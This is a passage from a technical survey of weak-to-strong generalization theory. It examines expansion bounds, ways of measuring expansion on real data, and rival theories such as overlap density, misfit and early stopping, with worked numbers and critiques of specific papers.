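This is the requirement on V in the definition of the robust neighbourhood. So Ñ(U) takes up at least as much of A as the smallest such set does, and robust expansion gives

P(Ñ(U) | A) ≥ P₁₋η(U, A) > c · P(U | B)

From here the earlier proofs apply, with Ñ(U) in place of N(U). It doesn't matter what the student does with the remaining neighbours.

Lemma B.1 bounds the share of inputs where the student is not η-consistent. If r(x) averages γ over a region, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds η on at most a share γ/η of the region. With γ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, that share is at most 20%, because if r(x) were above 0.1 on more than 20% of inputs, those inputs alone would bring the average above 0.02. The student in the opening example also has γ = 0.02, but its disagreements are spread evenly, so r(x) is 0.02 everywhere. Under the old standard it was not consistent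 on any input, but at η = 0.1 it is η-consistent on all of them.

Theorem 4.3 states that both main theorems, one on correcting the teacher's errors and one on unlabelled inputs, still hold with robust expansion and η-consistency. The student no longer has to keep the same prediction under every change to an input, but the data must expand even without their weakest connections. The sets that must expand now also include the inputs where the student is η-consistent but not fully consistent.

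### What the exchange costs

The inputs that the Markov step sets aside count as inconsistent in the error bounds. Suppose the teacher's error rate α is 20%, γ is 0.02 and η is 0.1, so that at most γ/η = 20% of inputs are set aside. These inputs add 2α/(1 − 2α) · γ/η, or 13.3 percentage points, to the bound on correcting errors (Theorem 4.1) and 26.7 points to the bound for unlabelled inputs (Theorem 4.2). Lang and colleagues also extend the self-training bound of Wei and colleagues in this way, and there they add 40 points.

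A larger η sets fewer inputs aside, but expansion must then hold after more weight is lost. The next table shows this for γ = 0.02 and the 950 unlabelled reviews. In the last column, the same 19,000 connections are spread evenly over the 1,000 labelled reviews.

| η | Inputs set aside, at most | Robust neighbourhood with 50 stock reviews | Robust neighbourhood with even connections |
|---|---|---|---|
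| 0.02 | 100% | 620 | 980 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 240 | 960 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 50 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 48 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 43 | 800 |

Even with evenly spread connections, c can fall sharply if few of them lead to the region in question. Suppose a group consists of many equal clusters, all inputs in a cluster are neighbours, and the teacher mislabels 20% of each cluster. Plain expansion from the correct region into the wrong one has c = 1. But only a fifth of a correctly labelled input's connection weight leads to the wrong region, and with η = 0.1 one may ignore half of that. So c drops to 0.5. For a student that disagrees with the teacher on 20% of inputs, Theorem B.1, the tighter bound on correction, then gives:

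| Average inconsistency γ | η | Inputs set aside, at most | Robust expansion c | Student's error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.9 | 8.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.04 | 12.5% | 0.8 | 16.3% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5 | 28.6% |

In the last row, the bound is higher than the teacher's error. The inputs set aside would account for 13.3% if c were still 1, and the weaker expansion adds the rest. A better choice of η hardly helps, since the lowest bound at γ = 2% is 27.6%, reached at η ≈ 0.08.

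The students do much better than the theorem's bound. With two labels, a student with the figures in the last row can be wrong on at most 3.3% of inputs, which happens when it mislabels about 2% of the clusters completely and copies the teacher's errors in another 6%. The bound is higher because it combines two worst cases. The Markov step assumes that the inconsistency is spread over as many inputs as possible, just above η on each, and the robust neighbourhood assumes that all the ignored connections lead to the region that matters.

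The second is a serious problem for teachers that label few examples. If the connections from a set U into the region A carry at most a fraction η of U's weight, we can ignore them all, and the robust neighbourhood in A is empty. The film-review rule labels about 8% of negative reviews and gets 11% of those wrong. If the paraphrases of an unlabelled review have the same mix, about 7% of its connection weight leads to the correct region and 0.9% to the wrong one. At η = 0.1, both robust neighbourhoods are empty and c is 0. Theorem 4.2 needs expansion into both regions, so η would have to be below 0.9%. With η that small, an average inconsistency of only 0.2% could mean setting aside more than a fifth of the unlabelled reviews.

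One could avoid this by counting only connections into the region in question, both for the robust neighbourhood and for the student's consistency. The proof of Lemma B.2 also works for these connections alone. But high average consistency over all paraphrases would no longer be enough. The student would have to be consistent on the few connections that lead to labelled reviews, including reviews the teacher labels wrongly.

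## Measuring whether real data expand

A test of the expansion condition has to use a finite sample, which usually leaves out a point's neighbours even if the whole distribution expands. For example, the 50,000 IMDb reviews probably include hardly any pairs that are paraphrases of each other.

The number of sets is another obstacle, because the condition has to hold for all of them. In half of the IMDb collection, the film-review rule mislabels roughly 110 negative reviews, which have more than 10³³ subsets. Checking whether a given set expands is easy, but finding one that doesn't, or confirming that none exists, is much harder. Lang and colleagues cite a 1981 proof by Manuel Blum and others that testing all subsets is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

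A test also needs true labels, since without them nobody can tell which inputs the teacher or the student got wrong.

### A search through generated images

Wei and colleagues addressed the lack of neighbours by using BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image of a chosen kind. This let them search all the images the network could produce, not just a fixed sample.

They generated 1,000 images for each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, trucks and fungi, and trained a classifier on them. It was right on 93.74% of new images, so the set of its mistakes has a probability of 6.26%. They measured the neighbourhood of this set.

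They then took 200 images from each class and adjusted the random numbers used to generate each image in 2,000 small steps, pushing the image towards a wrong classification while keeping it close to the original. For 20% of the images, the search found a misclassified image within a distance of 19.765. Wei and colleagues put this at an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pairs looked very similar to them. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 generated images were much further away. This supports their claim that the distribution can expand when the sample does not.

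The neighbourhood of the mistakes is therefore about 0.2/0.0626 = 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes, or larger if the search missed some neighbours. This is just above the factor of 3 that Wei and colleagues' self-training theorem requires. If every smaller set of mistakes in every class expanded as much, the theorem would limit the best student's error to 5.7% plus 2.9μ. They trained a student using the classifier's labels on 10,000 more images per class and a consistency penalty, and its error was 4.31%.

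However, the measurement covers only the full set of mistakes, while the theorem also covers its subsets. The mistakes as a whole can have a large neighbourhood even if some group of them has none. The result also depends on how close two images must be to count as neighbours. A factor of 3 needs a neighbourhood of 18.8%, so a slightly shorter distance could have put the result below the threshold. The search also looks for a single misclassified image, however improbable, so it measures plain expansion, and robust expansion could be much smaller.

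Wei and colleagues also tested the student on the misclassified images that the search had found, leaving out those almost identical to their starting image. The student classified 67% of them correctly and did better on those closer to the starting image, as one would expect if correct labels spread between neighbours. But the search had tailored these images to fool the first classifier, so any newly trained classifier might get many of them right. A second classifier trained on the original labelled images would have been a useful comparison.

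### Links within the sample

Some theories instead make assumptions about the sample's own graph. In *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022) study a method that gives each unlabelled example the average score of its neighbours, optionally mixed with a prior guess from hand-written rules. Lang and colleagues say this work assumes expansion on the sample graph, although its error bound contains no expansion factor.

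The bound sorts examples into rings by their number of steps from the nearest labelled example. For each ring, it compares the weight of the links leading outwards with the weight of those leading back towards the labels. Links leading outwards allow labels to spread in co-training, but here they weaken the guarantee, because averaging lets the uncertain scores further out influence the scores closer in. The bound also uses each ring's ratio of the weight of links between examples with different labels to the weight of links leading back. If no prior guess is available and every ring has twice as much weight leading out as back, the fourth ring's ratio counts eight times as much as the first ring's in the bound on the first ring's error. The proof also assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly within each ring, and it gives no guarantee for examples with no path to a label.

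In practice, most examples had no such path. Pukdee and colleagues started from 100 labelled examples and linked examples whose features, taken from a pretrained network, were closest. Counting those 100, plain label propagation reached 12% of a collection of YouTube comments, 9% of a collection of text messages and 1.6% of CDR, a biomedical text collection. All the labels it assigned were correct.

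Adding links does not solve the problem. When Pukdee and colleagues raised the average number of links per example on CDR from about 1 to about 100, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the propagated labels fell from 67% to 44%. Adding links increases expansion but reduces separation, because it also joins more examples with different labels.

Adding the rules' predictions raised coverage to 90% of the YouTube comments and 92% of CDR, but the rules covered almost as many examples without any propagation.

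### An oracle that supplies neighbours

Lang and colleagues create the missing neighbours. To measure how sets in a region B expand into a region A, they use what they call a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure that takes an input x from A and returns a neighbour n(x) in B. If n(x) belongs to a set U, then x is a neighbour of U. The estimate for U is therefore

ĉ(U) = (share of the sample from A with n(x) in U) / (share of the sample from B in U)

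Suppose U contains 90% of the sample from B, and the oracle returns a member of U for 72% of the sample from A. The estimate is then 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. Apart from sampling error, the estimate for this particular U may be too low but not too high, because an input whose supplied neighbour is outside U may have another neighbour inside it.

The next question is how far the estimates for a sample can be from the values for the whole distribution. Theorem 5.1 answers it using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of sets can divide in every possible way. Let V be the VC dimension of the sets that must expand, n_A and n_B the two sample sizes, and m their sum. Let q̄ be the smallest share of B that any of these sets takes up, and γ = n_B · q̄/n_A. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set satisfies

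ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ 4(4 + √γ) · √[(V · log(2em/V) + log(8/δ)) / (γ · n_A · q̄²)]

Here c(U) is the same ratio for the whole distribution, and e is the constant 2.718. (The printed theorem lacks the γ in the denominator, but the proof leads to it. Without it, the limit is too low whenever γ is below 1.)

The theorem works because only sets the student could generate have to expand. If the family contained every possible set, V would be unlimited and no sample would be large enough. For two labels, Lang and colleagues prove that the sets of a student's mistakes have a VC dimension no higher than that of the student's class of classifiers. The proof does not account for consistency, which could make the sets more complicated.

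The theorem shows that a test is possible in principle, but the sample sizes it requires are far too large to be practical. The film-review student is a linear classifier on 768 numbers, which has a VC dimension of 769. With q̄ = 0.5 and γ = 1, keeping the error within 0.1 takes about two billion inputs from A, but for negative reviews A may contain only about 110. General bounds like this one are usually very pessimistic, so the real error is probably much smaller.

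Finding the set with the lowest ratio is intractable even on a fixed sample, so Lang and colleagues use a heuristic. They train the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the reviews that the rule labels, and use the other 20% to decide when to stop training. Both steps use only the rule's labels. They calculate the ratio for each of the five students and take the lowest.

This can be too high as an estimate for every student in the class, because a sixth student might have a lower ratio. The five are also alike, since any two share at least 75% of their training reviews. But the proofs apply expansion only to the sets belonging to the student whose error is being bounded, so the ratios of these five students are enough to bound their errors.

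Calculating the ratios requires true labels, which makes the measurement less useful for prediction. Anyone who has those labels can count the student's errors directly. Lang and colleagues say they take the measurement to find out whether their assumptions hold in practice, not to improve training.

### Paraphrases of film reviews

In the IMDb experiment, the oracle is a chain of paraphrases. A pretrained paraphrase model first rewrites a labelled review without the words "horrible" and "incredible", which gives a neighbour that the rule leaves unlabelled. To get from a mislabelled review to a correctly labelled one, GPT-4 then rewrites a random sentence of this paraphrase to include the word that matches the review's sentiment. At each step, a classifier trained on true labels checks that the sentiment has not changed, and the procedure repeats until the paraphrase passes.

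These are the results for reviews that the rule labels. The bounds use the lowest expansion and the highest disagreement from the five runs:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion c, from correct answers into the wrong region | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
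| Student's error in the worst run | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Expansion in the reverse direction, from copied errors | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reverse expansion that the older theorem requires | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The bound is below the rule's error only for negative reviews, where the student did improve on the rule. Lang and colleagues take this as a sign that the theory can be used to distinguish cases where the student improves from cases where it doesn't. The difference is less clear in another of their tables, which gives averages over five runs. On positive reviews, the student's average accuracy is 69.1% and the rule's is 67.1%, so the student improved slightly on these too.

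That table also conflicts with the figure of 0.04. It gives an average accuracy of 95.5% on the negative reviews, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the average error is 4.5%, which is higher than the supposed worst. With that much variation, at least one of the five runs must have had an error above 5%. The tables may come from different runs. If not, the worst student's error was slightly above the printed bound.

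For reviews that the rule leaves unlabelled, the results are:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from wrong answers into the correct region | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion from correct answers into the wrong region | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error in the worst run | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are better than guessing, but they require correct answers to expand into the wrong region. Without this condition, Theorem B.3 would give only 84% for negative reviews and 58% for positive ones.

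The bound for negative reviews is sensitive to small changes in the measured ratio. If the ratio were 0.14 instead of 0.16, the bound would be about 73%, and below 0.135 the theorem would no longer apply. The uncertainty in the measurement is at least that large. In half of the collection, the rule correctly labels about 900 negative reviews. If the student is wrong on 15% of the unlabelled reviews, a ratio of 0.16 means it is wrong on about 22 of the 900 paraphrases. By chance, that number could easily have been 18, which would lower the ratio to 0.13.

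### What the ratios measure

Lang and colleagues do not describe any test of which reviews a student is consistent on, so their sets presumably contain all the reviews that it gets right, or all that it gets wrong. In that case, c for correct answers is the student's accuracy on the oracle's paraphrases divided by its accuracy on real reviews from the same region. For wrong answers, c is the corresponding ratio of error rates.

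The check on the paraphrases may therefore bias the results. The checking classifier appears to use the same SentenceBERT features as the student, so the two probably misclassify many of the same reviews. Rejecting every paraphrase that the checker gets wrong would then remove many that the student gets wrong, which would raise the ratios for correct answers and lower those for wrong answers. Part of the gap between the two directions, such as 0.85 against 0.17 for negative reviews, could come from this filter, so the older theorem's failure on positive reviews is less certain than it appears from the table.

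Lang and colleagues also left the share of inconsistent reviews out of the bounds to focus on expansion, so the printed values apply only to a perfectly consistent student. Nobody has shown that these students are close to perfectly consistent. For labelled reviews, every 1% of inconsistent reviews adds 0.65 percentage points to the bound for positive reviews and 0.23 points for negative ones. For unlabelled reviews, it adds 1.6 points for positive reviews and 4.1 for negative ones. The theorem for unlabelled negative reviews also does not apply if the student is inconsistent on more than about 2% of them.

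A student that copies the rule exactly is right on every review in the correct region and on every paraphrase that GPT-4 has moved there, because each contains the right word. The measured c is therefore 1, the highest possible value. Because the student never disagrees with the rule, the bound for negative reviews without the consistency term is −0.11/(1 − 0.22), or −14%, while its real error is 11%. Only consistency separates this student from one that has learned something, and the experiment did not measure it. Counting how often the student gives the two reviews in a paraphrase pair different labels could provide a first estimate.

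The bag-of-words student is close to this case, since it did no better than the rule. Lang and colleagues report no expansion values for it, although comparing the two students would have tested the theory better than comparing positive and negative reviews. The evidence comes from one student, one rule and one collection of reviews, and Lang and colleagues call their experiments limited in scope. The results make it plausible that errors and correct answers are connected through paraphrases, but they don't establish a value of c reliable enough for a guarantee.

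### Work since 2024

Later work has tended to assume expansion rather than measure it. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) states that expansion has been shown to be realistic for vision, citing the earlier analysis of self-training. The direct evidence in that analysis comes from the neighbourhood of one classifier's mistakes on generated images.

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) build on the theory of Lang and colleagues to train a model that judges single steps of biological reasoning, for example about how switching off one gene affects another. Several weak teachers label each step. Some are language models acting as judges, and others check how often a model continuing from that step reaches the right final answer. The error bound assumes a "soft" form of robust expansion, in which each step counts as partly correct and partly wrong, according to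 the probability that its label is right.

Chan and colleagues choose training data using two scores, which measure how much the teachers agree on a step and how much they agree, on average, on its 20 nearest neighbours. Every step has 20 nearest neighbours in the sample, so this avoids the problem of an empty graph, but some of those neighbours may be far away. The second score also doesn't measure expansion, because it doesn't compare the labels of different steps. If the teachers all make the same mistake throughout a neighbourhood, the score reaches its maximum, even though an isolated group of shared errors does not expand.

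## What other theories of weak-to-strong learning assume in place of expansion

Some later work keeps Lang and colleagues' condition and changes only where it applies. Chan and colleagues relax it for labels that are only probably right. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala instead specify which inputs the correct answers spread from. Other theories don't use neighbours and explain the student's gain by what the student can represent or how long it trains.

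### Overlap density

Shin and colleagues assume that each input contains an easy pattern that both models can use, a hard pattern that only the student can use, or both patterns. Inputs with both patterns are called overlap points, and their share of all inputs is the overlap density.

A student can't learn the hard pattern from hard-only inputs, because the teacher often mislabels them, or from easy-only inputs, because they don't contain it. Overlap points contain the hard pattern and have reliable labels, so their number determines how well the student can learn it, however large the rest of the training set is. In a simulation, adding overlap points made the student much more accurate on hard-only inputs, while adding easy-only or hard-only inputs did not.

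The theorem in the paper uses Lang and colleagues' definition of expansion on smaller regions. Sets of correctly labelled overlap points must expand into the mislabelled hard-only points with factor c. Let α_h be the teacher's error rate on labelled hard-only points and D_h the student's disagreement with the teacher there. Let D_o be the student's disagreement on the correctly labelled overlap points, and ρ the share of those on which it is inconsistent. If the student fits the teacher well enough on the overlap points, then

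student's error on hard-only points ≤ D_h + α_h − 2cα_h(1 − D_o − ρ)

Suppose the teacher mislabels 40% of the hard-only points and c is 0.8. A consistent student disagrees with the teacher on 35% of the hard-only points and 5% of the correctly labelled overlap points. The student's error on the hard-only points is then at most 14.2%.

The overlap density does not appear in this bound. Relative expansion compares shares of regions, so the bound is the same whether overlap points make up 1% or 50% of the data, as long as c and the student's disagreements stay the same. The density can matter only indirectly, for example because a student with few overlap points fits them badly. The claim that more overlap means more improvement therefore depends on the sample-size argument and on experiments.

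(A companion theorem adapts Theorem B.3 to hard-only inputs that the teacher left unlabelled. As printed, it assumes that these expand into the correctly labelled inputs in general, but the proof needs them to expand into the overlap points among those inputs.)

### The experiment on 19 datasets

Real inputs aren't labeled with the patterns they contain, so Shin and colleagues have to guess which inputs are overlap points. They classify an input as hard-only if the teacher is not confident about it. They count any other input as an overlap point if the internal activations it produces resemble those of some hard-only input.

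In the main experiment, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion on 19 datasets. Training changed only the student's final layer. For each dataset, Shin and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which the share of overlap points ranged from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. It stayed below the teacher's accuracy on some datasets, matched or slightly exceeded it on others, and on still others approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels. Shin and colleagues attribute the differences to how many overlap points a dataset has and how reliably their method finds them.

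Part of the rise could come from a lower teacher error rate, because replacing other inputs with overlap points also removes the ones the teacher was least confident about, which probably have the most wrong labels. On 15 of the 19 datasets, hard-only inputs made up most of the non-overlap inputs. Comparing overlap points with easy-only inputs would separate this explanation from the effect of overlap, but Shin and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation. They also didn't measure c, so the experiment supports the idea of overlap more than the theorem.

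### Misfit: when disagreement equals gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study regression, where the student predicts a number and its error is the mean squared difference from the true value. They assume that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds when only the final linear layer of a pretrained network is trained. They also assume that the set contains the true function, but they make no assumption about neighbours or the teacher.

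The student learns the function in its set that is closest to the teacher. The mean squared difference that remains between the two is the misfit, and

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The proof is geometric. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student's function towards the truth stays in the set, so it can't lead closer to the teacher. The directions from the student to the truth and to the teacher must therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Here the longest side joins the teacher to the truth, and its square is the teacher's error.

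The earlier example with three coin flips illustrates the theorem. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, and the student, which can't use v, learns 2u + z. The misfit is the mean square of v, which is 1. If the truth is ½u, the teacher's error is 4.25 and the student's is 3.25, so the gain equals the misfit.

Disagreeing with the teacher counts against the student in the expansion bounds but in its favour here. The two results are compatible. Charikar and colleagues' student is already as close to the teacher as its set of functions allows, so it cannot remove the remaining disagreement. Under expansion, a consistent student that disagrees with the teacher as little as possible does so only where the teacher is wrong, so its gain also equals its disagreement.

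### When the student cannot represent the truth

The misfit bound depends heavily on the truth being in the student's set. In the original coin-flip example, the truth is either ½u + v or −½u − v, and the student can represent neither. The misfit is 1 in both cases, but the student improves on the teacher only in the second.

Li and Cai give an exact formula that covers all these cases when the student's set is a linear subspace. The gain is the mean square of the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent, minus the mean square of the part of the truth that the student can't represent. If the truth is ½u + v, the teacher's v component is correct, so the gain is 0 − 1 = −1. If the truth is −½u − v, the teacher's v component is off by 2v, so the gain is 4 − 1 = 3. When the student can represent the whole truth, the gain equals the misfit.

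This also means a teacher's value depends on its student. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error. The expansion factor also depends on the student.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth. If the best function in the student's set has an error of ε, the bound increases by a constant times √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which may be larger than the misfit.

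In their simulations, gain and misfit were nearly equal. They also tested the bound as a way to choose among eight teachers for predicting properties of molecules, picking the teacher whose error minus misfit was smallest. This identified the teacher with the best student on two of three datasets. However, the simple bound failed as a guarantee. For the chosen teacher on one dataset, it was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39. Choosing a teacher this way also requires true labels to measure each teacher's error.

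### Misfit for classification

Charikar and colleagues left classification open. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classifiers that output probabilities. They measure error by cross-entropy, which is high when a classifier gives the true label a low probability. They measure misfit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and depends on their order. Ordinary training puts the teacher's probabilities first, but the geometric argument requires the student's to come first. Training must therefore penalise the student mainly for giving high probability to labels that have low probability under the teacher.

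The usual final layer of a classifier doesn't give a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k final layers. The result then holds up to an error term proportional to √(K/k), where K is the number of classes. In most experiments they used k = 100, which makes √(K/k) 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The latter is too large for a useful guarantee unless the constant multiplying it is small.

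On four language datasets, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 model to teach three larger ones. Every student had a lower loss than the teacher, and the larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas the theorem requires the gain to be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term. They attribute this largely to the truth lying outside the students' sets, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they replaced the true labels in the test with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, the gain and misfit matched better.

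Even where the bound holds, a lower loss doesn't guarantee fewer wrong labels. With two labels, a student that raises the probability of the correct one from 10% to 45% has a much lower loss but still chooses the wrong label. Expansion bounds directly limit how many labels are wrong.

### Random features and early stopping

Expansion and misfit bounds apply to a trained student, however long the training took. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the student's error at every point during training. Their networks have a layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and fits the truth as well as it can with them, while the student has infinitely many. The set-up comes from a 2025 paper by Medvedev and colleagues.

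Suppose the truth is a single pattern with a mean square of 1, and the teacher's error is 0.1. Because the teacher is the best fit its neurons allow, its output is 0.9 times the truth plus spurious patterns with a total mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the truth accounts for 0.01 of the error, and the spurious patterns account for the rest.

The student picks up some patterns faster than others. By time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern, where ψ measures how strongly the pattern is present in the random features. In a simplified case, ψ is 1 for the true pattern and 0.01 for all the spurious ones:

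| Training time | True pattern learned | Spurious patterns learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

Stopping training at time 5 makes the student's error about a ninth of the teacher's. With unlimited training, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

The student can't recover the tenth of the truth that is missing from the teacher's output, so its error can't fall below 0.1² = 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette prove in general that when the truth has a mean square of 1, the student's error is never below the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a corresponding limit. For a truth with a single level of complexity, Oliveira and Paquette show that stopping training at the right time brings the student's error within a constant factor of the square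 of the teacher's. If the truth combines several levels, the student may need a different stopping time for each, and the improvement can be smaller. The proofs concern formulas for the errors of very large networks, which Oliveira and Paquette assume real random networks follow. Their simulations match the formulas closely.

Early stopping may explain what expansion does not, which is why a student with the capacity to copy its teacher doesn't do so. It works here because the student learns the teacher's mistakes slowly. A teacher that fits the truth as well as its size allows makes few mistakes in the patterns that the student learns first. But if the teacher is a handwritten rule based on the word "incredible", and that word is prominent in the student's features, the student may learn the rule's mistakes early.

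### Networks that learn their features

In large language models, training usually changes the features too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses gradient descent in a small network whose features also change. Two of the three parts of each input contain signals that depend on the label, and the third is noise. Each signal is either easy or hard, and a hard signal can appear with either sign. The teacher is linear, so its responses to the two signs cancel out, and it is wrong on exactly half of the inputs that contain only hard signals. The student can have separate neurons for each sign.

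If data are scarce, the student fits all the pseudolabels, including the wrong ones, by memorising the noise in individual inputs. It still comes close to the best possible accuracy on new data if the number of inputs is above a certain threshold, but below that threshold the memorised noise ruins its predictions. Expansion bounds are compatible with this because they use the student's disagreement with the teacher across the whole population, and a student that agrees with every pseudolabel in its training set can still disagree with the teacher on new inputs.

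If data are abundant, the student's error on new inputs falls almost to zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with many pseudolabels. In experiments, Oh and colleagues found that training the student until it fits every pseudolabel raises its error back to about the teacher's level. Their proof requires a large enough share of inputs with both kinds of signal, the overlap points of Shin and colleagues.

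Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume a pretrained student. The student learns to predict a reward that is the sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains the direction for each task, but not the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that has learned a single task.

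The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the subspace for that task and learns from the teacher's outputs on them. The number of training steps it needs grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the dimension d of the whole space. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, the student needs about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. On the same basis, training the teacher takes 10 billion steps for a task whose lowest informative term has degree four.

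The student also retains what it knew about the other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task's true reward, with inputs from the whole space, can erase that knowledge when the tasks have similar directions. The theorem explains how a student can learn a task efficiently from a good teacher, which is a different result from pseudolabel correction. The teacher's error limits the accuracy the theorem guarantees, so it doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than the teacher on the teacher's own task.

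Both papers rightly criticise the expansion and misfit theories for not analysing gradient-based training. Lang and colleagues' theorems assume a student that already fits the pseudolabels and is consistent, but don't show that training produces one. Oh and colleagues derive the student's behaviour from the training steps, but only for two particular networks and for inputs made of orthogonal signals and Gaussian noise.

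### Removing wrong labels

Removing wrong labels before training leaves the student fewer of its teacher's mistakes to correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether an answer is right. They train it on true labels from a different dataset, then keep only the answers it rates most highly.

On general-knowledge questions, the teacher's average test accuracy was 52.6%, but 98% of its answers kept for training were right. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 77.3% before training and 84.9% after training on these answers. It reached 85.2% when trained on true labels and 83.8% when trained on a random selection of the teacher's answers, so it could overcome many of the teacher's errors even when the answers were not filtered.

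In terms of the expansion theory, this filter reduces α to about 2% and moves the discarded questions into the unlabelled region. Coverage expansion then matters most, and a filter that keeps only easy questions could leave some hard ones without labelled neighbours.

### Which theory covers which case

The theories give different reasons why the student doesn't copy all the teacher's errors:

| Theory | Central assumption | Why some errors are not copied | What the result measures |
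|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Correctly labelled inputs have enough mislabelled neighbours | The student gives neighbours the same label | Wrong labels |
| Overlap density | The same, from overlap points to hard-only points | The same | Wrong labels on hard-only inputs |
| Misfit | The student's functions form a convex set that contains the truth | The student can't represent them | Squared error or cross-entropy |
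| Random features | The teacher is the best fit for its size | Training stops before the student learns them | Squared error over time |
| Feature learning (Oh and colleagues) | Inputs consist of easy signals, hard signals and noise | The student learns hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds | Wrong labels after gradient descent |

Expansion doesn't extend directly to regression, because proofs that use it pass a label unchanged from one input to the next. In regression, neighbouring inputs can have slightly different true values, and these differences could add up along a chain of neighbours.

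Expansion also requires a choice of neighbourhood. Lang and colleagues' theorems hold for any choice, but they give no method for finding one that makes c large and keeps the student consistent. The misfit and random-feature theories avoid this choice by starting from the student's features, which may also help make the student consistent. In Oliveira and Paquette's networks, the student first learns patterns that vary slowly across the input space, so if training stops early, it gives similar outputs for nearby inputs without any penalty for inconsistency.

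Expansion can apply where these other theories do not, as with the film-review rule. The random-feature theory does not apply because the rule is not the best fit of any network, and the theory of Oh and colleagues does not apply because real reviews are not made of orthogonal signals. Misfit bounds allow any teacher and any distribution of inputs, but they require a student that can represent the truth, and the SentenceBERT student makes errors even when trained on true labels.

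A misfit bound would also apply only to reviews like those the student trained on, which are the few that the rule labels. Lang and colleagues can bound the error on the other reviews too, using the links between labelled and unlabelled reviews.
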